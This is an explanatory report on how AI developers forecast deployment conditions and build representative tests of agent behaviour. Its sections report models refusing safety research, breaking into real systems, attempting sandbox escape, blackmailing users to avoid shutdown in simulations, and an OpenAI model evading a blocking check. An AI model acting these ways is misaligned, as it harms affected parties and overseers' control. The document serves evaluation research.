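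In August, the group raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%, with about 75% as a central figure (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Part of the rise came from dropping some old predictions from the comparison. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the world was five months ahead of the story on one measure, how much AI speeds up AI progress. They calculated a speed-up of 1.7 times from METR's study of Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a probability below 4% to a speed-up that large by November. METR's estimate covers only one company and is rough. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's total acceleration were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

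The group's expected dates moved just as much. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. By August, his median was November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030. A tester who had scheduled tests for Kokotajlo's median date would have rescheduled them twice in eight months. It would be safer to tie the tests to an event the company can observe, such as the first request to let an agent work overnight, and to have them ready early.

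Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 solved 33%. An earlier study by the institute found that both experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record, had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

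Testers can't correct forecasts by assuming that experts are always too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a group of forecasters who overestimated benchmark scores. In a survey that the AI Futures Project cites, respondents expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81%. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. The direction of the error depends on the question, so testers can infer little from benchmark errors about whether a forecast of permissions or run lengths will be too high or too low.

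Nearly all of these scores are for capability or money. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI does in real work. By his calculation, AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. *AI 2027* had projected times more than 100 times longer. Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and faulty tools, and the forecasters had warned that times on benchmark tasks might not match times in real work. Even so, the gap is too large for testers to treat a benchmark figure as a description of use.

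The length of task that AI can manage also depends heavily on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years, if a computer can easily check the result. An agent rewriting a large program against a set of automatic checks might reasonably work alone for days, while an agent exploring a vague research idea may need correcting within the hour. A specification should therefore set a run length for each kind of work, based on how long people leave such agents alone.

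Predictions about the conditions of deployment are scarce, and hardly anyone has scored them with numbers. The AI Futures Project graded those in *AI 2027* in words. It judged that personal assistants had failed to become widely used, as predicted, and that people were giving agents more autonomy but instructing them through Slack or Teams less than the story suggested. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) makes a rare checkable prediction, that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents. Such a rule could change how freely people let agents spend their money. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) looks back at the annual report's 2025 forecasts and grades its own ten predictions as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

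A developer could build a better forecasting record with fairly little effort. Each quarter, it could write down what share of runs it expects to last over a day, or to have permission to spend money, and compare the forecast with its logs three months later. After two years, it would have eight scored forecasts of the quantities it needs.

### Whether to give scenarios probabilities

Climate scientists argued over a similar problem in 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and deliberately assigned them no probabilities. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers can't judge how serious a risk is without some idea of how likely it is. If experts refuse to estimate the probabilities, he argued, less knowledgeable people will guess them instead. Readers who see several scenarios may well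 assume that all are equally likely, or that the middle one is the forecast.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that scientists can estimate the probability of a physical event from repeated measurements, but the twenty-first century will happen only once. Emissions depend on choices people have not yet made, and on population, wealth and technology, which all affect one another. They feared that assigning a probability to a whole scenario would make a few experts' opinions look like measurements.

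A company that has yet to decide whether to give an agent access to payments would do better to ask its testers for a conditional forecast of what share of runs will involve a payment if it grants access. Asking them for the probability that it will grant access makes them predict the company's own decision. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which eight AI experts and ten superforecasters predicted the pace of progress and its effects on society, assuming certain developments had occurred. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead likewise clarified in August 2026 that their dates assume nobody deliberately slows AI development. A tester who ignored that condition would expect highly autonomous agents too soon.

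The company doesn't control customers' choices, such as whether to leave an agent running overnight. It still has to assume a figure for how many will, because even an unweighted average of the strata gives each one equal weight. Schneider's argument seems stronger here. Grübler and Nakicenovic's worry is a good reason to state a range instead of a single number, and to say where the range came from.

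Forecasters also need to be clear about what a probability refers to. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the institute asked its panel what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. It then reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised its report after the criticism, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Testers could similarly confuse "a 30% chance that day-long runs become common" with "30% of runs will last a day".

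Another difficulty is that adding a detail to a story often makes it seem more likely, even though it makes the story less probable because the detail must also come true. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in a 1983 paper. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a break in relations would follow. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together, although the combination can't happen without the break.

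In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working out the details is valuable even if that particular version of events is unlikely. Testers need the details because they can't build a test out of "agents will be more autonomous". But if a specification has five details, and each has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole specification has only a 33% chance of being right. Testers should therefore assign the weight to the broad class, such as all runs of about a day that a person checks no more than once, and treat the detailed specification as one example of it. Several specifications that differ in their details would represent the class better than one.

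### Two models and one uncertain share

Suppose a company must choose between two models, and only two of the strata matter. Model A misbehaves in 5 of 10,000 supervised tasks and 200 of 10,000 day-long runs. Model B misbehaves in 20 of 10,000 supervised tasks and 60 of 10,000 day-long runs. If *w* is the share of runs that last a day, the overall rates per 10,000 runs are

Model A: 5 × (1 − *w*) + 200 × *w*

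Model B: 20 × (1 − *w*) + 60 × *w*

| Day-long runs as a share of all runs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.9 | 20.8 |
| 5% | 14.8 | 22.0 |
| 9.7% | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| 20% | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| 40% | 83.0 | 36.0 |

Model A is safer overall until day-long runs make up about 9.7% of use, and Model B is safer above that. The company can calculate this threshold without a forecast. A's advantage on supervised tasks is 15 per 10,000 and B's advantage on day-long runs is 140 per 10,000, so the threshold is 15 / (15 + 140).

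The forecaster then only has to say whether the share will be above or below 9.7%, which is much easier than estimating the share itself. Two experts who expect 15% and 40% should choose the same model, even though their forecasts differ widely. If the range is 4–25%, as in the table of specifications, the forecast can't settle the choice, and the company knows it needs to find out more about the share.

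Planning only for the most likely scenario can also lead a company to choose the wrong model. Suppose there is a 70% chance that day-long runs stay at 2% of use and a 30% chance that they reach 40%. Model A is safer in the likelier case, so a company that considered only that case would choose it. But A does so much worse if day-long runs become common that its expected rate is about 31 per 10,000, compared with 25 for Model B.

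The flip point, the share of use in day-long runs above which Model B is the better choice, depends on the test results, so it also needs a range. If Model A's true rate in day-long runs is 100 per 10,000 instead of 200, the flip point is 27%, and if it is 300, the flip point is 5.9%. The flip point also depends on what the company wants to minimise. If misbehaviour in a day-long run does ten times as much harm as in a supervised task, and the company wants to minimise harm, the flip point is about 1.1%.

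Testers should therefore report the share at which the decision flips, along with each model's rate in each stratum and the range of shares they expect. People who distrust the forecast can then use their own figure. The company can also base a condition of release on that share. For example, it could choose Model A, limit day-long runs to 5% of use, and reconsider the choice before raising the limit.

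## How are test situations built for jobs and permissions that no user has yet granted?

Suppose a deployment specification lets an agent send payments while a person reads a summary of them once a week. To test a model under those conditions, testers have to invent the invoices, the bank's replies and the messages from colleagues. Psychologists had a similar problem when they wanted representative experiments without following people around all day, and Brunswik's student Hammond proposed a solution in 1966.

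### Real cases and invented ones

Hammond distinguished between substantive and formal sampling. In substantive sampling, experimenters take real cases from the environment, as Brunswik did with the student. In formal sampling, they build new cases that keep the environment's statistical structure. Dhami and colleagues describe this structure as the number of cues in a case, the values the cues take, how often each value occurs, how strongly the cues correlate, and how well each one predicts what people are trying to judge.

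Hammond and three colleagues used formal sampling in a 1987 study of road safety. They asked 21 highway engineers to judge 40 highways from ten features, such as lane width. The researchers took eight features from highway department records and measured the other two from videotapes. The engineers based some judgments on film of the road and others on bar graphs or formulas. The values in the bar graphs varied together just as they did on the real highways, even though the graphs looked nothing like roads.

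Formal sampling can go beyond existing records because the statistical structure need not come from a real environment. Dhami and colleagues note that researchers can sample from "possible populations" of situations, as when they invent an environment and study how people learn to make predictions in it. An AI tester could likewise write down the structure they expect next year's deployment to have and generate cases to fit it.

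How often task features occur together matters as much as how often each one occurs. Suppose a company expects 20% of an agent's tasks to be high-stakes, and expects people to closely watch 90% of those but only half of the rest. Suppose also that the agent misbehaves in 5% of unwatched high-stakes tasks, 0.5% of unwatched ordinary tasks and 0.1% of watched tasks of either kind.

| How the tester combines stakes and oversight | Unwatched high-stakes tasks, as a share of the test | Overall misbehaviour rate |
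|---|---|---|
| As the company expects | 2% | 0.36% |
| Correct share of each, combined at random | 8.4% | 0.65% |
| Every combination equally often | 25% | 1.4% |

The middle row shows an easy mistake. The tester has the right shares of high-stakes tasks and watched tasks, but overestimates the rate by about 80% because the test leaves out the link between high stakes and being watched.

With no logs, the tester needs another source for these correlations. Dhami and colleagues cite Stewart's (1988) suggestion that researchers who don't know the true correlations could work out what the participants believe them to be. For the payment agent, a tester could ask finance managers how often they would check a payment of $100 and one of $50,000. But the managers may overestimate how often they will check after six months without a problem.

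Berndt Brehmer, another psychologist in Brunswik's tradition, warned that formal sampling is "no easy road to success" because there may be too many combinations to test, so the researcher has to know which ones are important. Ten features with three levels each give 59,049 combinations. Hammond describes the same difficulty in *Thoughts Provoked by Bernard Wolf's Paper* (2005), where he recalls one of his students pointing out in 1950 that psychologists should sample variables as well as objects. Brunswik was delighted with the remark, but Hammond adds that a theory would be needed to supply the variables. AI testers have no such theory and mostly choose variables that seemed to matter in earlier failures.

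Testers who use formal sampling also assume that an agent will behave in much the same way in two cases with the same structure, whether it is working on invoices or on safety research. That is a strong assumption about a language model, which learned from text and may react to what a task is about.

### Changing one thing in a real run

Brunswik thought that experimenters could often combine sampling with deliberate changes, which he called a hybrid design. In a 1937 study of how people judge faces, he and Reiter built schematic faces by combining features, but left out combinations that looked unrealistic. In an experiment on perception, Holaday (1933) started with one full, lifelike case and removed its cues one by one. Brunswik regretted that hybrids would probably become more popular than fully representative experiments, though his own work moved towards them.

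*Causal Inference in Generalizable Environments* (Miller, Shaikh and colleagues, 2019) develops this into systematic representative design. Researchers identify the real situations that lead up to the behaviour they want to study, then recreate a sample of them in a virtual environment, such as a digital game. This is the "default control group", and the researchers check that people behave in it much as they do in everyday life. They then make copies of the environment, change something in each, and assign people at random to the original or a changed version. They can attribute any difference in behaviour to the change they made, and the sampled baseline connects the results to real life.

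A tester could apply this to the payment agent as follows:

1. Draw past runs at random in which the agent drafted payments for a person to approve.
2. Replay them unchanged in a simulated workplace, and check that the agent misbehaves about as often as it did in the logs.
3. Make copies in which the agent can also send the payment, copies in which a person reads only a weekly summary, and copies with both changes.
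4. Make further copies with a change that shouldn't matter, such as an extra sentence about the office, to see how much the results vary with wording alone.

A model can start every version of the same run with no memory of the others, so the versions differ only in what the tester changed and in chance. Psychologists don't have this advantage, because a person who has been through one version of a situation remembers it in the next.

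The copies with both changes are essential because the combined effect may differ from the sum of the separate effects. In this invented example, the agent seldom misbehaves unless it can make payments and nobody checks each one.

| | A person checks every payment | A person reads a weekly summary |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can only draft | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Agent can also pay | 0.3% | 3% |

Permission to pay alone raises the failure rate by 0.1 percentage points, from 0.2% to 0.3%, and looser oversight alone raises it by 0.2 points. A tester who varied one feature at a time would therefore predict a rate of about 0.5% for the two together, but the true rate is 3%. In 300 runs, the predicted rate would produce one or two failures and the true rate about nine. Measuring the smaller effects takes many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.2% and 0.3%, a tester would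 need about 39,000 independent runs of each version.

The logs can also correct the simulation, if its errors affect the original and changed versions by the same factor:

forecast rate = real rate in the old deployment × (simulated rate with the change ÷ simulated rate without it)

Suppose the agent misbehaves in 0.2% of real drafting runs, 0.1% of the unchanged replays and 1.5% of the changed ones. The rate is 15 times higher in the changed replays than in the unchanged ones, so the forecast is 0.2% × 15, or 3%. Using this ratio cancels simulation errors that affect both rates by the same factor. OpenAI relied on a similar cancellation when it compared simulations of two successive models. But the new payment tool exists only in the changed replays, so any error caused by implausible replies from the simulated bank won't cancel.

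Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the company's heavy internal use of Claude Mythos Preview as an autonomous agent with no permission to manage access controls, the settings that determine who may use which systems. Testers could take real internal runs in which the agent lacked access to something, add a simulated ability to grant that access, and see whether the agent gives itself access without asking.

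Run length is harder to vary because there is no single setting to change. Testers can run the simulation for several simulated days, but its mistakes will accumulate. Or they can start the agent on day three with invented notes and files from the first two days, but those describe decisions the model might not have made.

### One transcript with four endings

Anthropic ran a small experiment of this kind in 2026, after discovering that Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the exercise's fictional target. Anthropic changed one piece of evidence at a time in the transcript of this incident and had the model continue from there.

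| Change to the transcript | Continuations in which the model still acted on the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a business that was several years old | 67% |
| A notice that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, probably because the model had already recognised that it was, but evidence that nobody had authorised the attack made a large difference. After the notice, most of the remaining actions only read information. This suggests that how clearly the instructions state a permission's limits is worth varying in test scenarios about new permissions.

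The same list may not suit every model. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make that claim less plausible, the model acknowledged possible real-world harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

These experiments have a real baseline, as Miller and colleagues recommend, but it is a handful of dangerous moments, not a random sample. They can therefore show what affects a model's behaviour at such a moment, but not how often one will arise.

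### A simulated job inside an AI company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has built test situations for the whole job of research assistant at a leading AI company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the growing use of AI for research at large laboratories could give a model opportunities to weaken the safeguards of future systems or put subtle bugs in the tools that monitor them.

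Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage such research: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. In every scenario, the model has to improve, change or monitor an AI model, and could quietly do the work badly. The researchers built the scenarios from four factors:

- Motivation is the purpose of the research. Some purposes concern safety, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or to report people to the authorities by mistake. Others are ordinary, such as improving its mathematics.
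- Activity is the method, such as writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor.
- Replacement threat is whether the model under study is the same one that is doing the research.
- Autonomy is whether the model works alone or with a user.

The researchers built on Petri, Anthropic's tool for inventing test scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and wrote the tools' results. Without further guidance, it tended to invent suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. So the researchers intercepted the requests that the coding agent Claude Code sends to Anthropic, worked out which tools it has and how it manages information, and copied these into a scaffold, the software that connects a model to its instructions and tools. In their scenarios, the model being tested appears to be working in an internal version of Claude Code at Anthropic.

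The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but people who reviewed a sample of them judged every one a false alarm, usually because the model had a reasonable justification for doing something less than ideal. The researchers point out that a sabotage grader is difficult to tune without a confirmed case.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined safety research, for example on the grounds that a model's self-preservation is sometimes valid or that an AI system shouldn't help train itself. Opus 4.1 refused much less, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. For the two models that refused often, refusals depended mainly on the purpose of the research. Whether the model was working on its own replacement had no overall effect. Changing the purpose while keeping much the same methods therefore changed the models' behaviour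 considerably, which makes it risky to rely on formal structure alone.

The refusals also limit what the clean result can show. If a model refuses half of 300 tasks, testers see only 150 runs in which it could have sabotaged the task, and by the rule of three they can rule out sabotage rates above 2% of accepted tasks instead of 1%. The tasks it refuses may also be the ones it would be most likely to sabotage. A company that wants a useful research assistant will probably train the model to refuse less, and the model will then do tasks for which testers have no record of its behaviour.

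Refusals sometimes did not last the whole run. When the models worked alone, they often signalled that they had finished without attempting the task, and the simulated system reminded them to continue. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 occasionally did the task after two or three reminders. A test that stopped at the first reply would have counted these runs as refusals.

The Institute's own use of Sonnet 4.5 provides a small check on how realistic this result is. The model refused to help format the study's scenario descriptions, saying it didn't want to assist with research involving deception. In another case, it refused to edit transcripts until a researcher explained in writing why the work was important. Refusals like those in the simulation therefore happen in real use, though rarely in the Institute's experience. However, the explanation ended the second refusal, and a real laboratory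 would probably give its assistant more background than a test scenario does.

### How the simulator changes the sample

Sonnet 4.5 ran the scenarios, so it had a large influence on what the test contained. Souly and colleagues had told it to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made harmless tasks more provocative. For example, it changed a task about improving mathematics into one about teaching models to solve homework problems instead of giving good teaching advice, and models sometimes refused the altered task.

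The researchers then removed this pressure. Refusals of general research fell for Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for the early Opus 4.5. The researchers had changed both the simulator's instructions and the activity descriptions, so nobody can tell which change mattered.

The simulator could also rewind a conversation and try another approach if the model refused or suspected a test. The researchers therefore reported results for the last version of each conversation, for any version, and for the average over all versions. The last version shows how convincing a scenario the simulator could eventually produce. It does not reliably show how often a deployed model would refuse, because the simulator abandoned many attempts that ended in refusal.

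The researchers chose the safety-related purposes partly because earlier versions of two of the models had reacted to them in unusual ways, so these purposes are not a representative sample of research either. This choice makes sense in a search for sabotage, but it means the share of refusals in the study is not an estimate of how often a research assistant will refuse work at an AI company.

### Whether the setting or the job gives the test away

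Souly and colleagues distinguish two causes of evaluation awareness. Environment-driven awareness comes from flaws in the simulation, such as a user who doesn't write like a person. Task-driven awareness comes from the job itself. For example, a model that knows it mostly fixes web pages may reasonably suspect a test when asked to retrain its successor.

To separate the two, the researchers used three sets of transcripts. The first came from the Institute's real use of Claude Code. For the second, they summarised the tasks in those sessions and ran them again in the scaffold, so the tasks were the same but the environment was simulated. The third contained the sabotage scenarios, which used the same scaffold but different tasks.

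They then showed the three Claude models a real transcript and a simulated one, and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. When both transcripts concerned routine tasks, the models' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The most accurate, the early Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But all three identified the sabotage scenarios much more reliably, often citing the high stakes and sensitive subject matter when explaining their answers.

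Some models also said, without being prompted, that they might be in a test. When they reasoned before acting, Sonnet 4.5 did this in 36.3% of cases and the early Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers couldn't read its chain of thought.

This is good evidence that the scaffold reproduces routine coding well, and it fits OpenAI's finding that a second model with enough help can imitate an agent's tools. It is weaker evidence that the scaffold would reproduce an unfamiliar job. The researchers had real coding sessions to compare with the simulated ones. No such sessions exist for an agent with new powers over payments, and the simulator has to invent more of that agent's surroundings.

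### When suspicion is acceptable

Some tasks may unavoidably make a model suspect that it is being tested, because the most worrying tasks are ones that models probably don't do yet. Souly and colleagues argue that the model's behaviour in such a test can still represent its behaviour in use if it would meet the same tasks once deployed, because it would suspect a test there too.

This argument is reasonable for the first days of a new job. A model's training data contain no example of a real company giving it that job, so it has about the same reason to suspect a test during the test as on its first real day. That reason weakens as the job becomes common. While a kind of task appears only in tests, a model that suspects a test is always right, but if real tasks later outnumber tests by 99 to one, a well-informed model should put the probability of a test at 1%. A newer model may learn about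 the job from its training data, and any model may learn about it from its instructions.

A long run may also make the agent less likely to suspect that it is being tested. By the third day of real work, an agent may have seen colleagues change their minds, builds fail for ordinary reasons, and its own earlier work come back with comments. A one-hour test gives it no such evidence that the work is real.

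An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of runs when it suspects a test and 2% when it doesn't, and it suspects a test in 90% of test runs but 10% of real ones.

Test: 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

Deployment: 0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 2% = 1.81%

The test makes the deployment look about six times safer than it is. If the model instead misbehaves more when it suspects a test, and the two figures are swapped, the test exaggerates the danger by the same factor. Testers can get a rough idea of the direction of the error by comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. The comparison is imperfect because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, and the scenarios that raise its suspicion may also be more likely to prompt misbehaviour.

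### Rebuilding accidents in simulation

When Anthropic rebuilt its security incidents as simulations, it found that models behaved worse when they thought they were being tested, the opposite of what people usually worry about. In the main scenario, the model has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a practice computer, but the exercise has a fault and the only solution lies outside the permitted area. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system, 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

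In every harmful run that Anthropic reviewed, the model had expressed a belief that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as a simulation in about three-quarters of its harmful runs. In the rest, it treated the computers as real but the people it met as bots or actors.

The original incidents give some support to Souly and colleagues' argument, because Mythos 5 had expressed the same belief while it was connected to the real internet. A real situation can therefore raise the same suspicion as a simulated one, but the model's actions have real consequences. However, the incidents were tests that had gone wrong, and the instructions had told the model that it had no internet access. An agent in an ordinary job would have less reason to believe that nothing it did was real.

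Anthropic is also cautious about the rates because a model in the rebuilt scenario is right to think it is in a simulation. If messages from a supposed colleague read as though a language model wrote them, the tested model has good reason to conclude that the colleague is fake. Its behaviour is then weak evidence of how it would treat a real person.

Anthropic also tested whether models would try to escape a sandbox, a sealed-off area meant to contain their actions, when they couldn't otherwise finish a task. The scenarios involved ordinary software and data work rather than security exercises.

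| Model | Severely harmful action in the faulty security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its released models in all of these replications, but by its own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the two columns is zero, so a model's rank in one test doesn't predict its rank in the other. Eight models are too few to show that the two tendencies are unrelated in general. Still, both tests were meant to measure recklessness when a task is impossible, and a company that ran only one would have picked a different safest model depending on which test it ran.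 Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, but it was the third most likely to do severe harm in the security exercise.

The company built a third scenario from parts of the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It kept the technical steps simple so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of the eight models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs. This control shows that the scenario can elicit the behaviour from a model inclined to it, which the eight models' results alone could not show.

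### Starting points taken from real sessions

Testers can make a test less artificial by starting a model partway through a real session. Anthropic placed several models at the decisive points in three of the incident transcripts and recorded whether they continued towards harm on the next turn. Opus 5 held back almost every time in the Mythos 5 transcript, about half the time in the Opus 4.7 transcript, and almost never in the transcript of an unreleased research model, differences that an average over the three would hide.

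As in OpenAI's replayed chats, another model wrote the early part of each transcript, and Opus 5 might never have reached that point by itself. Anthropic also sampled only one turn in most of these tests, so a model that paused to check something and then continued the attack would look as safe as one that stopped. Hochberg similarly objected in 1966 that the photographs in Brunswik's later experiments kept much of a real scene but left out what people learn by moving around in it.

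These sessions came from security exercises, so they are a poor starting point for questions about payments or research. For those, a company could take its own staff's everyday sessions and add a new permission or remove a check at a natural point. The tasks, files and phrasing would be real, and only the changed part would need to be invented. But the results would still reflect how the company's engineers work, and an accountant might instruct the same agent very differently.

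### How often the invented situation will occur

To turn a rate from a constructed scenario into a forecast, testers need to estimate how often the situation will occur, and Anthropic doesn't know how often its models will face an impossible task or an unclear authorisation. If an agent like Opus 5 faces such a situation in one of every 10,000 tasks, a 31% rate adds about 3 severely harmful runs per 100,000 tasks. If it faces one in every 100 tasks, the rate adds about 310. The true rate within the situation is probably lower than 31%, since the automated auditor was trying to make the model misbehave.

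AISI's fully simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra have the same limitation. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that a pre-release version of the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the result concerns what Astra tends to do without them. The simulation prevented real harm, but it also left open whether Astra would have acted the same way against real systems. The comparison between the models is more informative than either figure alone, because a scenario that provokes both is likely to inflate both rates, but part of the gap could exist because one model detected the simulation more often than the other.

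Some scenarios are designed to reveal possible failures rather than estimate how often they occur. In a 2025 study of models that turn against their users, Anthropic simulated a hypothetical future use of an agent that could operate a computer. In some scenarios, models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown. A 2026 update from Anthropic added four failures in high-stakes simulations, including agents that covertly changed code and agents that helped users commit fraud. The company presents these as early warning signs, not real incidents. They show that a model can behave this way in at least one situation, which helps people decide what to monitor. But that situation may not arise in the deployment, and a scenario writer who wants a clear result may have removed every harmless option that a real workplace would offer.

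### Situations that nobody thought to write

Before its security incidents, Anthropic had never tested a model on an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted area. The scenario was fairly easy to write once the company knew about it, and Anthropic now includes it in the tests before each release. Brehmer's objection applied here, because the hard part was knowing which combination to build.

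Lists of risks can guide the choice of test situations, but the lists change. In April 2026, Anthropic based its assessment of Mythos Preview on six ways a model could cause serious harm, which it called sufficiently representative. By August, its risk report listed eight, adding interference with other AI developers' research and with government decisions. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company also raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents.

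The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, that dealing with eight listed dangers is strong evidence only if the developer hadn't prepared for those specific eight. Otherwise, success on the list is weak evidence about dangers that aren't on it. A developer could therefore ask an outside team to write scenarios from the same deployment specification and keep them secret until the model is finished. If the model does well on the developer's scenarios but badly on the secret ones, the developer's set doesn't represent the deployment well enough.

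Secret scenarios would still miss some kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic's August report separates misalignment that appears across many inputs from "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears under conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. Anthropic is less confident that the expected harm from the second kind is low, and thezvi finds the argument that it is low weak because it rests mostly on past experience. He adds that the narrow condition could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Souly and colleagues say their study has the same gap, because a model might sabotage research only when it is very sure that nobody will catch it. Their most realistic simulations were of routine coding, where there was little to sabotage, and the models recognised the scenarios with more opportunity for sabotage as simulations.

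## Can a limited deployment supply the first usage data?

A company can get real records of a new kind of use from a limited deployment, in which it gives a few users the new access, monitors their runs and can stop them. Nobody has to invent the bank's replies or guess what people will ask for, and the runs can include situations that no scenario writer thought of.

For the agent that may soon make payments, the company could proceed like this:

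1. Choose 20 users. Let the agent pay only regular suppliers, cap each payment at $100, and hold every payment for a day before it goes out.
2. Record every run in full, including the payments that a person or a monitor stopped.
3. Estimate how often each kind of situation came up and how often the agent misbehaved in it. Write new tests for any situation that the existing tests lacked.
4. Compare the results with a standard set before the trial began, and either stop or relax one limit, such as raising the cap to $1,000.
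5. Treat the runs under the new limit as a new sample.

The last step is easy to skip, but payments to regular suppliers are no guide to payments to new ones.

AI companies already have a first stage of limited deployment, because their staff use new models before customers do. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, say this period typically lasts weeks or months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch, and Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it.

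### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such trial. The company gave staff limited access to a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. When the model ran into a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

In one case, the model published its results on a public website, although its instructions allowed it to post them only on Slack. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem, and disguised what it was doing after an automatic check blocked its first attempt. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this kind of behaviour. In the first case, the model took about an hour to get past the restriction, so a half-hour test would have ended too early. That case occurred during an internal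 evaluation, however, so not all of these discoveries came from ordinary work.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. The model had been bad at remembering its instructions during long runs, so OpenAI trained it to do this better. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run instead of judging each action separately, since a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. The monitor can pause a session and ask the user whether to continue. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It doesn't give the number of users or runs, so outsiders can't calculate an upper limit on the misbehaviour rate from those weeks.

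Anthropic had a similar experience with Mythos Preview. According to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting the model work more widely as an agent internally, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model, so a misbehaviour rate from those weeks would not apply to the final version.

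These cases are good evidence that internal use can expose failures that tests miss. They don't show how often this happens, because companies are more likely to write about trials that exposed failures than about those that didn't.

### Turning incidents into tests

An incident-derived evaluation is a test that recreates the conditions of a real failure. Its advantage over an imagined scenario is that the situation has occurred at least once. OpenAI says that improving its model's results on such tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. If so, these tests have a connection to deployment that most constructed scenarios lack.

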